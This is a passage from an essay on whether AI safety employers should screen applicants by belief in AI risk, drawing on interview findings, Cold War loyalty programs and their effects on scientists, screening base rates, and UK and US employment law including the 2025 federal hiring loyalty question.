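| Campaigning for a pause in AI development | 1 was in favour | 3 thought it a mistake |
| Research into the inner workings of AI models | 6 considered it among the most promising | 2 were negative about it |

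The counts are minimums, because McLean did not raise every subject with everyone. Five people also thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. All three companies were founded partly out of concern about safety.

Two people with similar levels of worry could want opposite policies. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%. She was more worried that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power, which she put at around 5%, so she wanted companies to release AI models openly and let ordinary people have their own. Another interviewee saw the misuse of open models as the main threat to humanity's survival. An employer that asked only whether AI might cause a catastrophe could hire both of them, and they would disagree about whether it should release its models.

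This counts against the strongest version of the claim that screening makes staff think alike. Many of the decisions safety organisations face are about regulation, openness and which research to fund, and people who believe in AI risk disagree about all three. But no one in the sample could argue that the danger was imaginary, which is the position a belief requirement excludes.

Some interviewees also worried about conformity. Eight called the field too insular, and four said people in it didn't think enough for themselves. Alex Turner objected to the hero worship of a few leading thinkers. Holly Elmore suspected that some of the insularity was deliberate, because people wanted to work only with those who shared their views. Richard Ngo thought that the field looked as if it was seeking power, partly because it favoured people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants, and that such habits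 had led many outsiders to distrust it.

McLean chose people partly for their range of opinions, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, so the sample can't show how common each view is. The interviewees also came from different organisations, so they could disagree with one another even if each worked among colleagues who agreed. Schneider warned about that kind of uniformity within an organisation.

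An employer could check this by asking its staff McLean's questions in an anonymous survey every year. If new hires give a wide range of answers and people who have been there for five years all give the same answer, dissenters are either leaving or changing their minds. Linking each person's answers across years, using code numbers instead of names, would show which.

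## What Cold War loyalty programs did to science

Few employers have checked whether screening for belief drives out dissenters or teaches them to keep quiet. The best evidence comes from the United States in the early Cold War, when the government investigated the loyalty of millions of its employees and social scientists asked some of them how the investigations had changed their behaviour. The government paid particular attention to scientists because some knew how to build atomic bombs.

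In earlier wars, the authorities relied mainly on loyalty oaths, according to the encyclopedia entry *Loyalty-Security Programs*. Oaths work only on people who take them seriously, so officials who had collected many unreliable ones turned to investigations.

### What counted as disloyalty

In March 1947 President Harry Truman ordered a loyalty investigation of everyone entering civilian federal employment. *Executive Order 9835* (Truman Library) directed investigators to consult the files of the FBI, military intelligence, local police and the House Committee on Un-American Activities, and to ask applicants' schools, former employers and referees about them. Departments also had to send the FBI the names of all their existing staff.

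Conduct such as spying, leaking documents or serving another government's interests counted as evidence against people. Advocating revolution also counted, as did belonging to any group that the attorney general had designated as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive, or having a "sympathetic association" with one. The sympathy criterion did the most to turn the investigation into a screen for belief, because someone could meet it without having done anything.

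Investigators could question applicants directly. The Civil Service Commission (1952) sent an applicant for a job as a writer two sets of questions to answer under oath, one of them only about loyalty.

Accused employees could have a hearing before a board of at least three people from their own department, and could bring a lawyer and witnesses. But the department could keep the charges vague for security reasons, and investigators could withhold informants' names. Employees could appeal to the head of the department and then to a central Loyalty Review Board, which could only give advice.

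At first, a loyalty board needed reasonable grounds to believe that an employee was disloyal before it could recommend dismissal. *Executive Order 10241* (Truman, 1951) lowered the standard to "a reasonable doubt" about the employee's loyalty, so a board could now recommend dismissal even if it was unsure.

*Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953) went further, requiring that employing someone be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". The head of each department decided whether it was. The order ended appeals to the central board and barred anyone dismissed under the program from other federal jobs unless officials made a specific finding in their favour.

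Without a central board, departments could reach opposite conclusions about the same person. The Harvard Crimson's *The Eisenhower Administration* (1956) describes how the State Department cleared Wolf Ladejinsky, a land reform expert, before the Department of Agriculture suspended him. The Air Force removed a reserve officer, Milo Radulovich, because his sister was a Communist.

### More resignations than dismissals

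According to an early progress report from the attorney general, covered in Time's *Some Were Disloyal*, the government had found 2,110,521 employees loyal and investigated 6,344 others further. In 44 of those cases, the employee only shared a name with a suspect. *Loyalty Boards in U.S.* (1951), from the New Zealand newspaper The Press, gives the totals four years into the program. The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* gives estimates for the program's peak years, when it screened more than five million people.

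| Count | Judged disloyal or dismissed | Resigned | Resignations per dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early progress report | 59 | 883 | 15 |
| March 1947 to April 1951 | 308 | 3,103 | 10 |
| 1947 to 1956 (estimates) | 2,700 | 12,000 | 4 |

The government dismissed only about one in 1,850 of the people it screened. Many more resigned, and nobody established how many of them were disloyal. Some probably had something to hide. The State Department reported that in 51 cases over five years the employee left before its board reached a decision, and that some of those who resigned faced serious charges. Others may have left because fighting a charge was expensive. One federal employee said that a stenographer with a family to support might do better to find another job as soon as she got a letter of inquiry.

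That advice comes from *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* (Jahoda and Cook, 1952), which also cites an official statement that about 60 employees were cleared after full investigation for each one who was not. Being cleared did not undo the harm of being investigated. Jahoda and Cook heard of an elderly woman, close to retirement, who had belonged to welfare organisations out of Christian charity. Her case lasted a year or more, and she became violently ill before the board acquitted her.

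### A clearance for geneticists and an oath for professors

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons and research, ran its own clearances. Nobody could see its restricted data without a background investigation. One of its regional offices handled about 700 doubtful cases in three years, and 56 of them reached a formal hearing. It cleared 28 of those people and turned down 18. The other ten cases were still open or ended without a decision.

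The procedure also deterred people who could have passed it. The geneticist George Beadle wrote in Caltech's magazine, Engineering and Science, that some very able scientists had refused to advise the commission. They expected to be cleared, but thought it absurd to need a clearance for work on general genetics, which involved no secrets. Beadle compared this to clearing a man who digs post holes for the security fence. A count of rejected applicants would not include these scientists.

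The University of California is a purer case of belief screening, because most of its professors had no secrets to sell. Its president, Robert Sproul, proposed an anti-communist oath in March 1949, according to the UC Irvine School of Humanities. *The Loyalty Oath at the University of California*, from the Free Speech Movement Archives, explains that he apparently hoped to stop the state legislature from taking control of loyalty matters at the university.

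The university's governing board, the Regents, argued that they had to protect academic freedom from "ruthless, fanatical, and subversive minorities", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Fight on California Oath Continues* (1950). The faculty also opposed employing Communists, by a vote of four to one, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *University of California Faculty Votes Not to Employ Communists*. But they disliked the oath and claimed that their own screening worked better.

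Today in Civil Liberties History's *University of California Regents Adopt Loyalty Oath* reports that 81 people who refused to sign the oath got hearings, and that the Regents fired 31 of them in August 1950. Nobody had accused any of the 31 of being a Communist. People who objected to being asked lost their jobs, while a Communist willing to lie could sign the oath and keep teaching.

In October 1952 the Supreme Court of California ordered the university to reinstate them, on the narrow ground that state law already covered the matter. David Saxon, a UCLA physicist who was one of the 31, later became president of the University of California system (Winter 2005, *Saxon refused to sign communist oath*).

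### Oppenheimer's hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, and advised the government after the war. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. A three-member board heard the case the following spring, judged him loyal, and recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) agreed in June 1954. It held that it had to judge his "character, associations, and loyalty", so it could deny clearance to someone who was loyal.

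The case against Oppenheimer mixed three kinds of evidence. He had had many Communist friends and relatives. In 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend's suggestion that scientists might pass information to the Soviet Union. He had also advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb when the government asked for his advice.

A security officer would reasonably worry about Oppenheimer's lie, whatever his politics. Using his advice against him was harder to justify, because it showed other advisers that an unwelcome opinion could end a career. The Federation of American Scientists describes the shock among scientists, and within weeks of the decision it sent the commission proposals for a fairer procedure. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision because the commission had run an unfair process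 and broken its own rules.

### Fuchs, Hall and Qian

Defenders of the programs were responding to a real danger. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos as part of the British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 18 when he joined the laboratory, did the same. Both acted more from conviction than for money. Fuchs was a committed Communist, and Hall thought it dangerous for one country to have the bomb to itself.

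Both men passed wartime vetting, before Truman's order, so their spying doesn't show that the loyalty program failed. If anything, Fuchs's case supports asking about beliefs. He had joined the German Communist Party before he fled the Nazis, and British officials had reports of this when they cleared him. However, decoded Soviet messages later led investigators to both men. Fuchs confessed in 1950. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but the government never charged him.

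In the preamble to his order, Truman conceded that nearly all federal employees were loyal "beyond question", but he treated the presence of even one disloyal person as a threat. This is a strong argument for screening staff at a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. If one spy can save an enemy years of work, wrongly excluding a few dozen honest scientists might be worth it. The argument is much weaker for screening a clerk who handles published statistics.

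The program was poor at catching spies. The Week's *Removing ‘the enemy within’* says that about 25,000 in-depth investigations did not find a single one. Fear of being investigated may well have led some spies to resign or never apply, but it also put off loyal people, and the figures don't separate the two groups.

Wrongly excluding someone can also strengthen a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and applied for American citizenship in 1949. The next year the government withdrew his clearance because it believed he had been a Communist in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials kept him in the United States for five years. He left in 1955 and went on to lead China's missile program.

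The screening took away Qian's work and his main reason to stay, after he had applied for US citizenship. He might have returned to China anyway, since he had family there and the new government wanted his skills.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a good test would have made many such mistakes, because spies are rare. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council's scientific review of lie detector tests, gives an example of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The example assumes a more accurate test than the research on polygraphs justifies, one that would rate a random spy as more suspicious than a random loyal employee about 90% of the time.

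The examiners can choose how suspicious a result has to be before someone fails:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

The employer has to fail 1,598 loyal people to catch eight of the ten spies, or about 200 for each spy caught. The odds formula for a values interview gives the same answer, because a failed test multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by five, from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200.

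The strict setting fails only 39 loyal people, but four-fifths of the spies keep their jobs. It classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, compared with 99.9% if everyone were passed without a test.

An AI company could face similar odds. Suppose it interviews 1,000 people, one of whom would steal its most valuable model, and its interview is as accurate as the sensitive setting. The company would have an 80% chance of rejecting the thief but would also reject about 160 honest candidates. No values interview is known to be nearly that accurate.

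The National Research Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for screening staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories, though they might deter spies and prompt confessions as long as people believed they worked. It said that if an agency did use the test, a failure should lead to a detailed investigation rather than dismissal. The council also warned that too much faith in the test could make agencies careless about other protections. An AI company could similarly neglect its computer security if it trusts its interviews to keep out thieves.

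### What people stopped saying

The social psychologists Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook studied how loyalty screening affected people who kept their jobs. They approached 70 professional federal employees in Washington, two of whom refused to take part, and also interviewed 15 university teachers. They asked what a loyal colleague should do if a friendly neighbour turned out to be an accused communist, then let the conversation continue freely, often for hours.

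Many of the employees had become careful about things that no order prohibited. One burned his old copies of a left-wing magazine because he didn't know what else to do with them. Another began catching an earlier bus to avoid regular passengers who talked about politics. A third recalled that a year or two before, colleagues had argued every side of the question of whether communist China should join the United Nations, but said he would not believe his ears if someone came into the office and argued for it now.

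This last example affected the government's work, because officials who never hear the case for a policy can't judge it well. Hiring had changed too. A senior employee said that managers in his department turned down any applicant they even vaguely suspected of being "anything but a conservative", and told the applicant that they had filled the job another way. He was sure the department was losing first-rate people, and he blamed fear of Congress rather than the official program.

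Jahoda and Cook did not try to find a representative sample, and presented their results as ideas for further research. Most of the employees thought some security measures were necessary. Some had hardly changed their behaviour, including one who said he would fight any charge on principle.

In 1955, after the worst of the accusations, the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens ran a much larger survey, described in Tiede's *Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind* (2022). Their interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges, asking among other things whether they had toned down anything they had written lately for fear of controversy. About half were neither worried nor cautious, a third were worried but had not changed their behaviour, and a sixth were worried and had become cautious.

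These proportions are hard to interpret because there was no earlier survey to compare them with. Two eminent reviewers disagreed about whether the results showed that teachers were intimidated. Teachers did have reason to worry, since *The Academic Mind*, the book in which Lazarsfeld and Thielens published the survey, counted 990 incidents that threatened teachers' careers, according to the review *A New Study Shows What Happened to Social Scientists*.

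The professors most willing to tolerate communists on campus were also the most apprehensive, so the pressure was greatest on those who disagreed most with the accusers. Apprehension rose with the quality of the college but fell again at the very best ones. Lazarsfeld and Thielens suspected that administrators there did more to protect their staff, though they had little direct evidence. Jahoda and Cook had similarly noticed that employees who trusted their boss to back them seemed the least affected.

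Neither study focused on physicists or engineers, and neither could measure the research that people decided not to do. But both suggest that a screen can change what people say even when it leads to few dismissals, and that managers can limit the harm by openly defending staff who disagree.

### How AI employers differ from loyalty boards

AI safety employers who ask about belief in AI risk use people's opinions to predict their conduct, as the loyalty boards did, and some of the same problems follow. A sceptical researcher at a safety organisation may keep quiet about a flaw in the case for AI risk if she thinks her job depends on accepting that case. Applicants who don't know which opinions are acceptable may hide any that seem unusual, much as federal employees avoided organisations that were not on the attorney general's list in case those organisations were added later. Employers that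 reject applicants without giving reasons add to this uncertainty.

Being rejected by an AI lab has much milder consequences than failing a Cold War loyalty investigation did. Truman's order created a central index of everyone whose loyalty the government had investigated, and Eisenhower's made it hard for anyone dismissed to work for another department. *The Social Origins of the Second Red Scare in the United States* (Storrs, 2015) describes destroyed careers and untold thousands of people struggling to find work. A researcher whom Anthropic turns down can apply to Google DeepMind the next day, and no committee will question her neighbours. The US government is also subject to constitutional limits that do not bind private companies.

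Private employers can still do serious harm if they act together. Cogley's *Report on Blacklisting* investigated how private groups in the 1950s kept "controversial" people out of radio and television. AI safety has no known blacklist, but it is a small field where a few funders support many organisations and people often find jobs through personal connections. If those organisations all required the same belief, a sceptic who failed one interview would probably fail the others. A machine learning engineer could easily find work outside the field, but an AI safety policy specialist might not.

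Questions about AI risk are also more relevant to the job than Cold War loyalty questions were. A safety researcher may work every day on the factual question of whether AI could cause a catastrophe, while a geneticist's political friendships had nothing to do with research on fruit flies.

### Vetting for theft and coercion

AI companies have good reason to vet staff who can access their models and other secrets, because thieves and foreign governments want them. This vetting can be separate from belief screening. A vetter needs to know whether candidates have lied about their employment history, taken undisclosed payments or mishandled confidential data, and whether someone could pressure them through debts or threats to their family. None of this depends on how likely candidates think an AI catastrophe is, and a vetter can check much of it against records.

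The loyalty programs mixed disloyalty with other security risks. Eisenhower's order listed dishonesty and vulnerability to coercion alongside sympathy with subversive groups. Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program* cites a count of 8,008 people who left government as "security risks". The reasons had nothing to do with loyalty for 5,912 of them, nearly three-quarters, but the public could easily have taken all of them for suspected traitors.

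Even vetting for vulnerability to coercion can turn into a demand for conformity. The same order listed "sexual perversion", a term officials applied to gay employees, partly because they thought blackmailers could exploit them. Prologue Magazine describes a 1950 Senate inquiry at which a police officer claimed that about 3,700 federal employees were gay, a figure that was largely a guess. Dismissing people for being gay also increased the risk of blackmail, because employees had more to lose if they were exposed.

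The 1953 order had one rule worth copying, which made the depth of an investigation depend on how much harm someone in that job could do. An AI company could thoroughly vet engineers who have access to its models, vet recruiters lightly, and let candidates respond to anything it finds. It would also need to restrict and record access to the models, since some thieves will pass any vetting.

Belief in AI risk is no substitute for these precautions. Hall gave away secrets partly because he feared what one country might do with the bomb. An employee who thinks AI could kill everyone might likewise leak a model's details to a rival or a government, believing this would make the world safer. The security engineer who puts the risk at one in ten thousand has less reason to do so, and the company would learn more from her record of keeping secrets than from her estimate.

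## Where the law limits hiring by belief

A private AI company in California can probably reject a candidate for doubting AI risk without breaking the law. A nonprofit in London would face a greater legal risk, and a US government institute would face an even greater one. No court or tribunal seems to have published a ruling on belief in AI risk, so any answer has to be inferred from cases about other beliefs.

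Suppose four employers turn down the security engineer who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten thousand, and each gives that estimate as its only reason. These are predictions that no court has tested:

| Employer | Her best legal argument | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit in London | The law protects philosophical belief and the lack of it | Arguable |
| Company in San Francisco | State law protects political activity | Weak, because an estimate is not an activity |
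| Nonprofit in Washington, D.C. | City law protects political affiliation | Very weak, because her estimate has nothing to do with a party |
| US government institute | The Constitution limits tests of belief for public jobs | Fairly strong, unless the job involves setting policy |

### Philosophical belief in the United Kingdom

In Britain, the *Equality Act 2010* forbids public and private employers to discriminate against applicants because of religion or belief. "Belief" includes any philosophical belief or a lack of belief. The government's notes on the Act give humanism and atheism as examples of beliefs that qualify, and loyalty to a football team as one that does not.

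The tests for a philosophical belief come from *Grainger Plc and Others v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson lost his job at Grainger, a property company, which said he was redundant, but he said it was because of his views. According to Crealectics' *The Need to Mitigate Climate Change* (2021), which reproduces the judgment, Nicholson believed that humanity was heading towards catastrophic climate change and that people had a moral duty to prevent or limit it. Mr Justice Burton, in the Employment Appeal Tribunal, held that this could be a philosophical belief. He did not decide whether the belief was the reason for the dismissal, and the two sides later settled.

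Here are Burton's five tests, with a guess at how a tribunal would apply each one to views about AI:

| Test | AI-risk belief | Disbelief in AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| The person genuinely holds it | Passes, unless the candidate made it up for the interview | Passes |
| It is more than an opinion that rests on what is currently known | Uncertain | Probably fails if it is only a low estimate |
| It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour | Passes, since it concerns human survival | Probably passes |
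| It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance | Probably passes | Passes if the person has thought it through |
| It is worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and other people's rights | Passes, unless it includes support for violence against AI developers | Passes |

The main dispute would be whether the view is a belief or an opinion. That test comes from the case of Andrew McClintock, a magistrate who objected to placing children with same-sex couples partly because he thought there was too little research on the effects. The appeal tribunal treated this as an opinion that better evidence could change. A candidate who puts the risk from AI at 10%, and names two experiments that would lower that estimate to 2%, sounds a lot like McClintock, while one who changed careers because she thinks everyone has a duty to prevent extinction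 sounds more like Nicholson, who had given up flying.

Nicholson's belief also relied on science, which Burton saw as no reason to deny a philosophical belief protection. But UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010) points out that the decision did not entirely resolve how such beliefs relate to scientific evidence. If tribunals apply the test strictly, the law will give the least protection to people who hold their views provisionally, as employers who test reasoning want candidates to do.

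The security engineer's estimate probably wouldn't qualify as a philosophical belief. It may not need to, because if belief in AI risk qualifies, the Act also protects people who lack it. The employer's best reply would be that belief in AI risk is only an opinion about the evidence and so doesn't qualify, but an organisation whose website describes preventing extinction as a moral duty would find that awkward to argue. It is also unclear who counts as lacking the belief. A candidate who puts the risk at 5% has a weaker claim to lack it than the engineer does, even if the employer requires 10%.

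Schedule 9 of the *Equality Act 2010* contains a narrow exception that applies even when the Act protects a belief. An employer may require a particular belief if the nature or context of the work makes it an occupational requirement and requiring it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An organisation with an ethos based on religion or belief can also rely on that ethos, but must still justify the requirement for the particular job. A humanist charity could probably require its chief executive to be a humanist, but would struggle to justify the same requirement for an accountant.

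A safety nonprofit would have its best case for using the exception when hiring a director or spokesperson whose job is to persuade the public that AI could cause a catastrophe. For a researcher, a tribunal would probably ask why a work test or a rule of conduct wouldn't be enough. The exception is very unlikely to apply to a payroll specialist.

An employer relying on an ethos would also have to argue that belief in AI risk is a philosophical belief. If it won that argument, the law would protect sceptics in every job the exception doesn't cover.

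### Private employers in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It does not protect political or philosophical opinions as such. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, counts some moral and ethical beliefs as religious if people hold them as strongly as others hold traditional religious views. But it excludes social, political and economic philosophies, and an estimate of AI risk is even further from religion than those.

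A candidate rejected for doubting AI risk would have a much better claim than the security engineer if her doubts were religious. Suppose she tells an interviewer that AI cannot wipe out humanity because God would not allow it. An employer that rejected her for this answer would be rejecting her for a religious belief. Interviewers who ask candidates why they consider the risk low will sometimes hear answers like this.

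Some states and cities go further than federal law. Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities or affiliations, or to influence them with the threat of losing a job. In a 1979 case about gay rights, the California Supreme Court interpreted political activity broadly and treated job applicants as protected too.

Employers in California are safer asking candidates how likely they think an AI catastrophe is than asking whether they support a pause in AI development. A candidate who lost a job offer for campaigning against an AI safety bill, or for signing a petition in favour of a pause, could argue that the employer punished political activity. An employer with a good reason to ask about policy, such as a group hiring a lobbyist, would do better to ask whether the candidate can argue for its position.

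The District of Columbia, where many AI policy groups work, forbids discrimination by political affiliation. Its law defines affiliation as belonging to or endorsing a political party, so it does not protect an applicant for thinking AI is harmless.

### Public employers and the First Amendment

The US government has less freedom than a private company to screen hires by belief, because the First Amendment protects people's beliefs from government pressure. The limits on public employers were much looser in the time of the Cold War loyalty boards. Most of the present rules come from three Supreme Court cases about politicians who gave government jobs to their supporters.

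In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), a new Democratic sheriff in Illinois had dismissed staff for not being Democrats. The court ruled this unconstitutional, except for policymaking jobs. *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), about two Republican lawyers in a public defender's office, replaced that exception with a more precise one, under which the government has to show that party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for doing the job effectively.

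*Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990) extended the rule to hiring. The state's governor had frozen hiring, and his office looked at applicants' voting records and political donations when deciding on exceptions, according to OnLabor's *The Loyalty Litmus Test in Federal Hiring*.

Beliefs unrelated to political parties also have some protection. In *Baird v. State Bar of Arizona* (1971), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Arizona had refused to admit to the bar. Four justices held that a state may not exclude someone from a profession solely because of her beliefs, according to Justia.

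### The essay question of 2025

The most recent test of these rules began in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a new plan for federal hiring. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the civil service, published the plan that May. It added four short essay questions to applications for most jobs at or above grade GS-5, which pays less than $50,000 a year in Washington, according to Lawfare.

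Applicants were asked how a commitment to the Constitution had inspired them to seek the job, according to PEER's *Merit Hiring Plan* (2025). The question that led to a lawsuit was how they would help "advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities". They had to pick one or two orders or priorities that were significant to them and explain how they would carry them out, according to Protect Democracy's *“Loyalty hiring” is politicizing the civil service. It’s illegal* (2025). Lawfare adds that the plan called for a final interview with agency leaders or their delegates to confirm "organizational fit and commitment to American ideals".

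Three unions sued in November 2025. They argued that the question forced applicants to voice support for the president, deterred people who refused to pretend to support him, and let officials choose staff by their politics. Their complaint relied on *Elrod*, *Branti* and *Rutan*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*.

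OPM's director, Scott Kupor, replied that the questions were optional and that agencies could not consider political or ideological beliefs when hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring*. OPM (2026) later told agencies that they had to include the questions but could not screen anyone out for leaving them blank. This protection is limited, since a manager comparing two applicants can still see who praised the president's policies and who didn't answer.

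On 11 September 2026 George O'Toole, a federal judge in Boston, blocked the Trump administration's "loyalty" question for civil service applicants. He pointed out that the government had asked it of people applying to be crane operators, air traffic control specialists and couriers of nuclear materials (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants*). He thought the unions challenging the question were likely to show that the government had "no legitimate governmental interest in inquiring into the political beliefs of applicants" for these jobs. By then more than 70,000 job advertisements had included the question, according to AFSCME (2026), one of the unions.

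The order is preliminary, so the unions have not yet won the case. O'Toole also found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had (Wagner, 2026, *Judge halts 'favorite EO' question on federal job applications*). But a week later OPM told agencies to ignore those answers, according to AFGE (2026), another of the unions. OPM's replacement question focuses less on applicants' politics and more on their ability to follow instructions (Wagner, 2026, *Following court order, OPM replaces "favorite EO" question for jobseekers*).

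A government AI institute that required belief in AI risk would run into similar trouble. AI risk has become a political issue, and the First Amendment also protects nonpolitical beliefs, so it probably wouldn't be enough to argue that the belief is about science, though that is partly true. By analogy with *Branti*, the institute would need to show that the belief is necessary for doing the particular job well. It might be able to show this for a senior official who sets policy on catastrophic risks, but not for the engineer who maintains its servers. Asking candidates how they would test whether a model deceives its users would be much safer, because a sceptic can answer that as well as a believer.

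### When an interview counts as a test

Even where a private American employer can legally reject sceptics, it can break the law if its interview rejects a disproportionate number of women or Black candidates, for example. For this reason, Arthur and colleagues insist that a measure of fit is a test once an employer uses it to hire. If a test disproportionately excludes a protected group, the employer has to show that the test is related to the job. Even then, an applicant can win by identifying an equally useful method that excludes fewer people in that group and that the employer refuses to adopt.

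Under guidelines that the EEOC and other agencies issued in 1978, regulators generally treat it as evidence of a disproportionate effect when one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

Almost no one has studied whether measures of fit have this effect. Arthur and colleagues found one study of firefighters in which the gap between Black and white people on a measure of fit was 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 1.05 on a multiple-choice test. They see little reason to expect groups to differ in their values, but worry that interviewers' personal preferences could create a gap.

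Even a gap of 0.39 standard deviations could push the ratio of pass rates below four-fifths. If scores follow a bell curve and half of the higher-scoring group passes, about 35% of the other group will pass, a ratio of 0.70. If the interview passes 80% of the higher-scoring group, about 67% of the other group will pass, a ratio of 0.84. An interview that rewards familiarity with the AI safety community's vocabulary could produce such a gap if most people who know it come from the same group.

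The employer would then need evidence that fit predicts an outcome the guidelines accept, such as job performance, errors, absence or length of service. According to Arthur and colleagues, job satisfaction and commitment to the organisation do not qualify, although fit predicts them best. Evidence that fit makes the organisation as a whole more effective would not be enough either. Fit's link with retention would help an employer more than its weak link with performance.

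This makes some arguments for belief screening hard to use in court. For example, an employer may sincerely want to avoid empowering someone who will later found a company like Mechanize, but it would find it hard to present what people do after they leave as part of their job performance.

In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about disproportionate effects. Applicants can still bring such cases themselves, but they have no such case against an interview that rejects every sceptic of AI risk if it passes men and women, and people of every race, at similar rates.

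### What an employer should write down

An employer that wants to be able to defend a values interview needs most of its evidence before anyone complains. At a minimum, it should keep:

- a description of the job's duties, with the reason that each thing the interview measures matters for them
- the set questions, and a scoring guide that predates the first interview
- each interviewer's scores and notes, written before the interviewers compare their opinions
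- the specific reason for each rejection, since "not a fit" could mean almost anything
- pass rates by sex, race and age group, which someone other than the interviewers should collect
- later performance ratings from managers who have not seen the interview scores, and the dates when people left.

Federal rules require employers covered by Title VII to keep hiring records for at least a year, and longer if someone files a charge. A year is too short to find out whether the interview predicts anything, so an employer that wants to check would need to keep the scores longer.

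A small nonprofit will never hire enough people to validate its interview statistically. Its best protection is to ask about things that are plainly part of the job, such as how a candidate would handle an ambiguous safety test, and to avoid screening for belief in jobs that don't require it.

UK data protection law treats information about political opinions and philosophical beliefs as especially sensitive, and employers need a specific legal ground to hold it. If belief in AI risk counts as a philosophical belief, this rule could cover a spreadsheet of candidates' risk estimates. An interviewer who scores only how candidates reason doesn't need to record the estimates.
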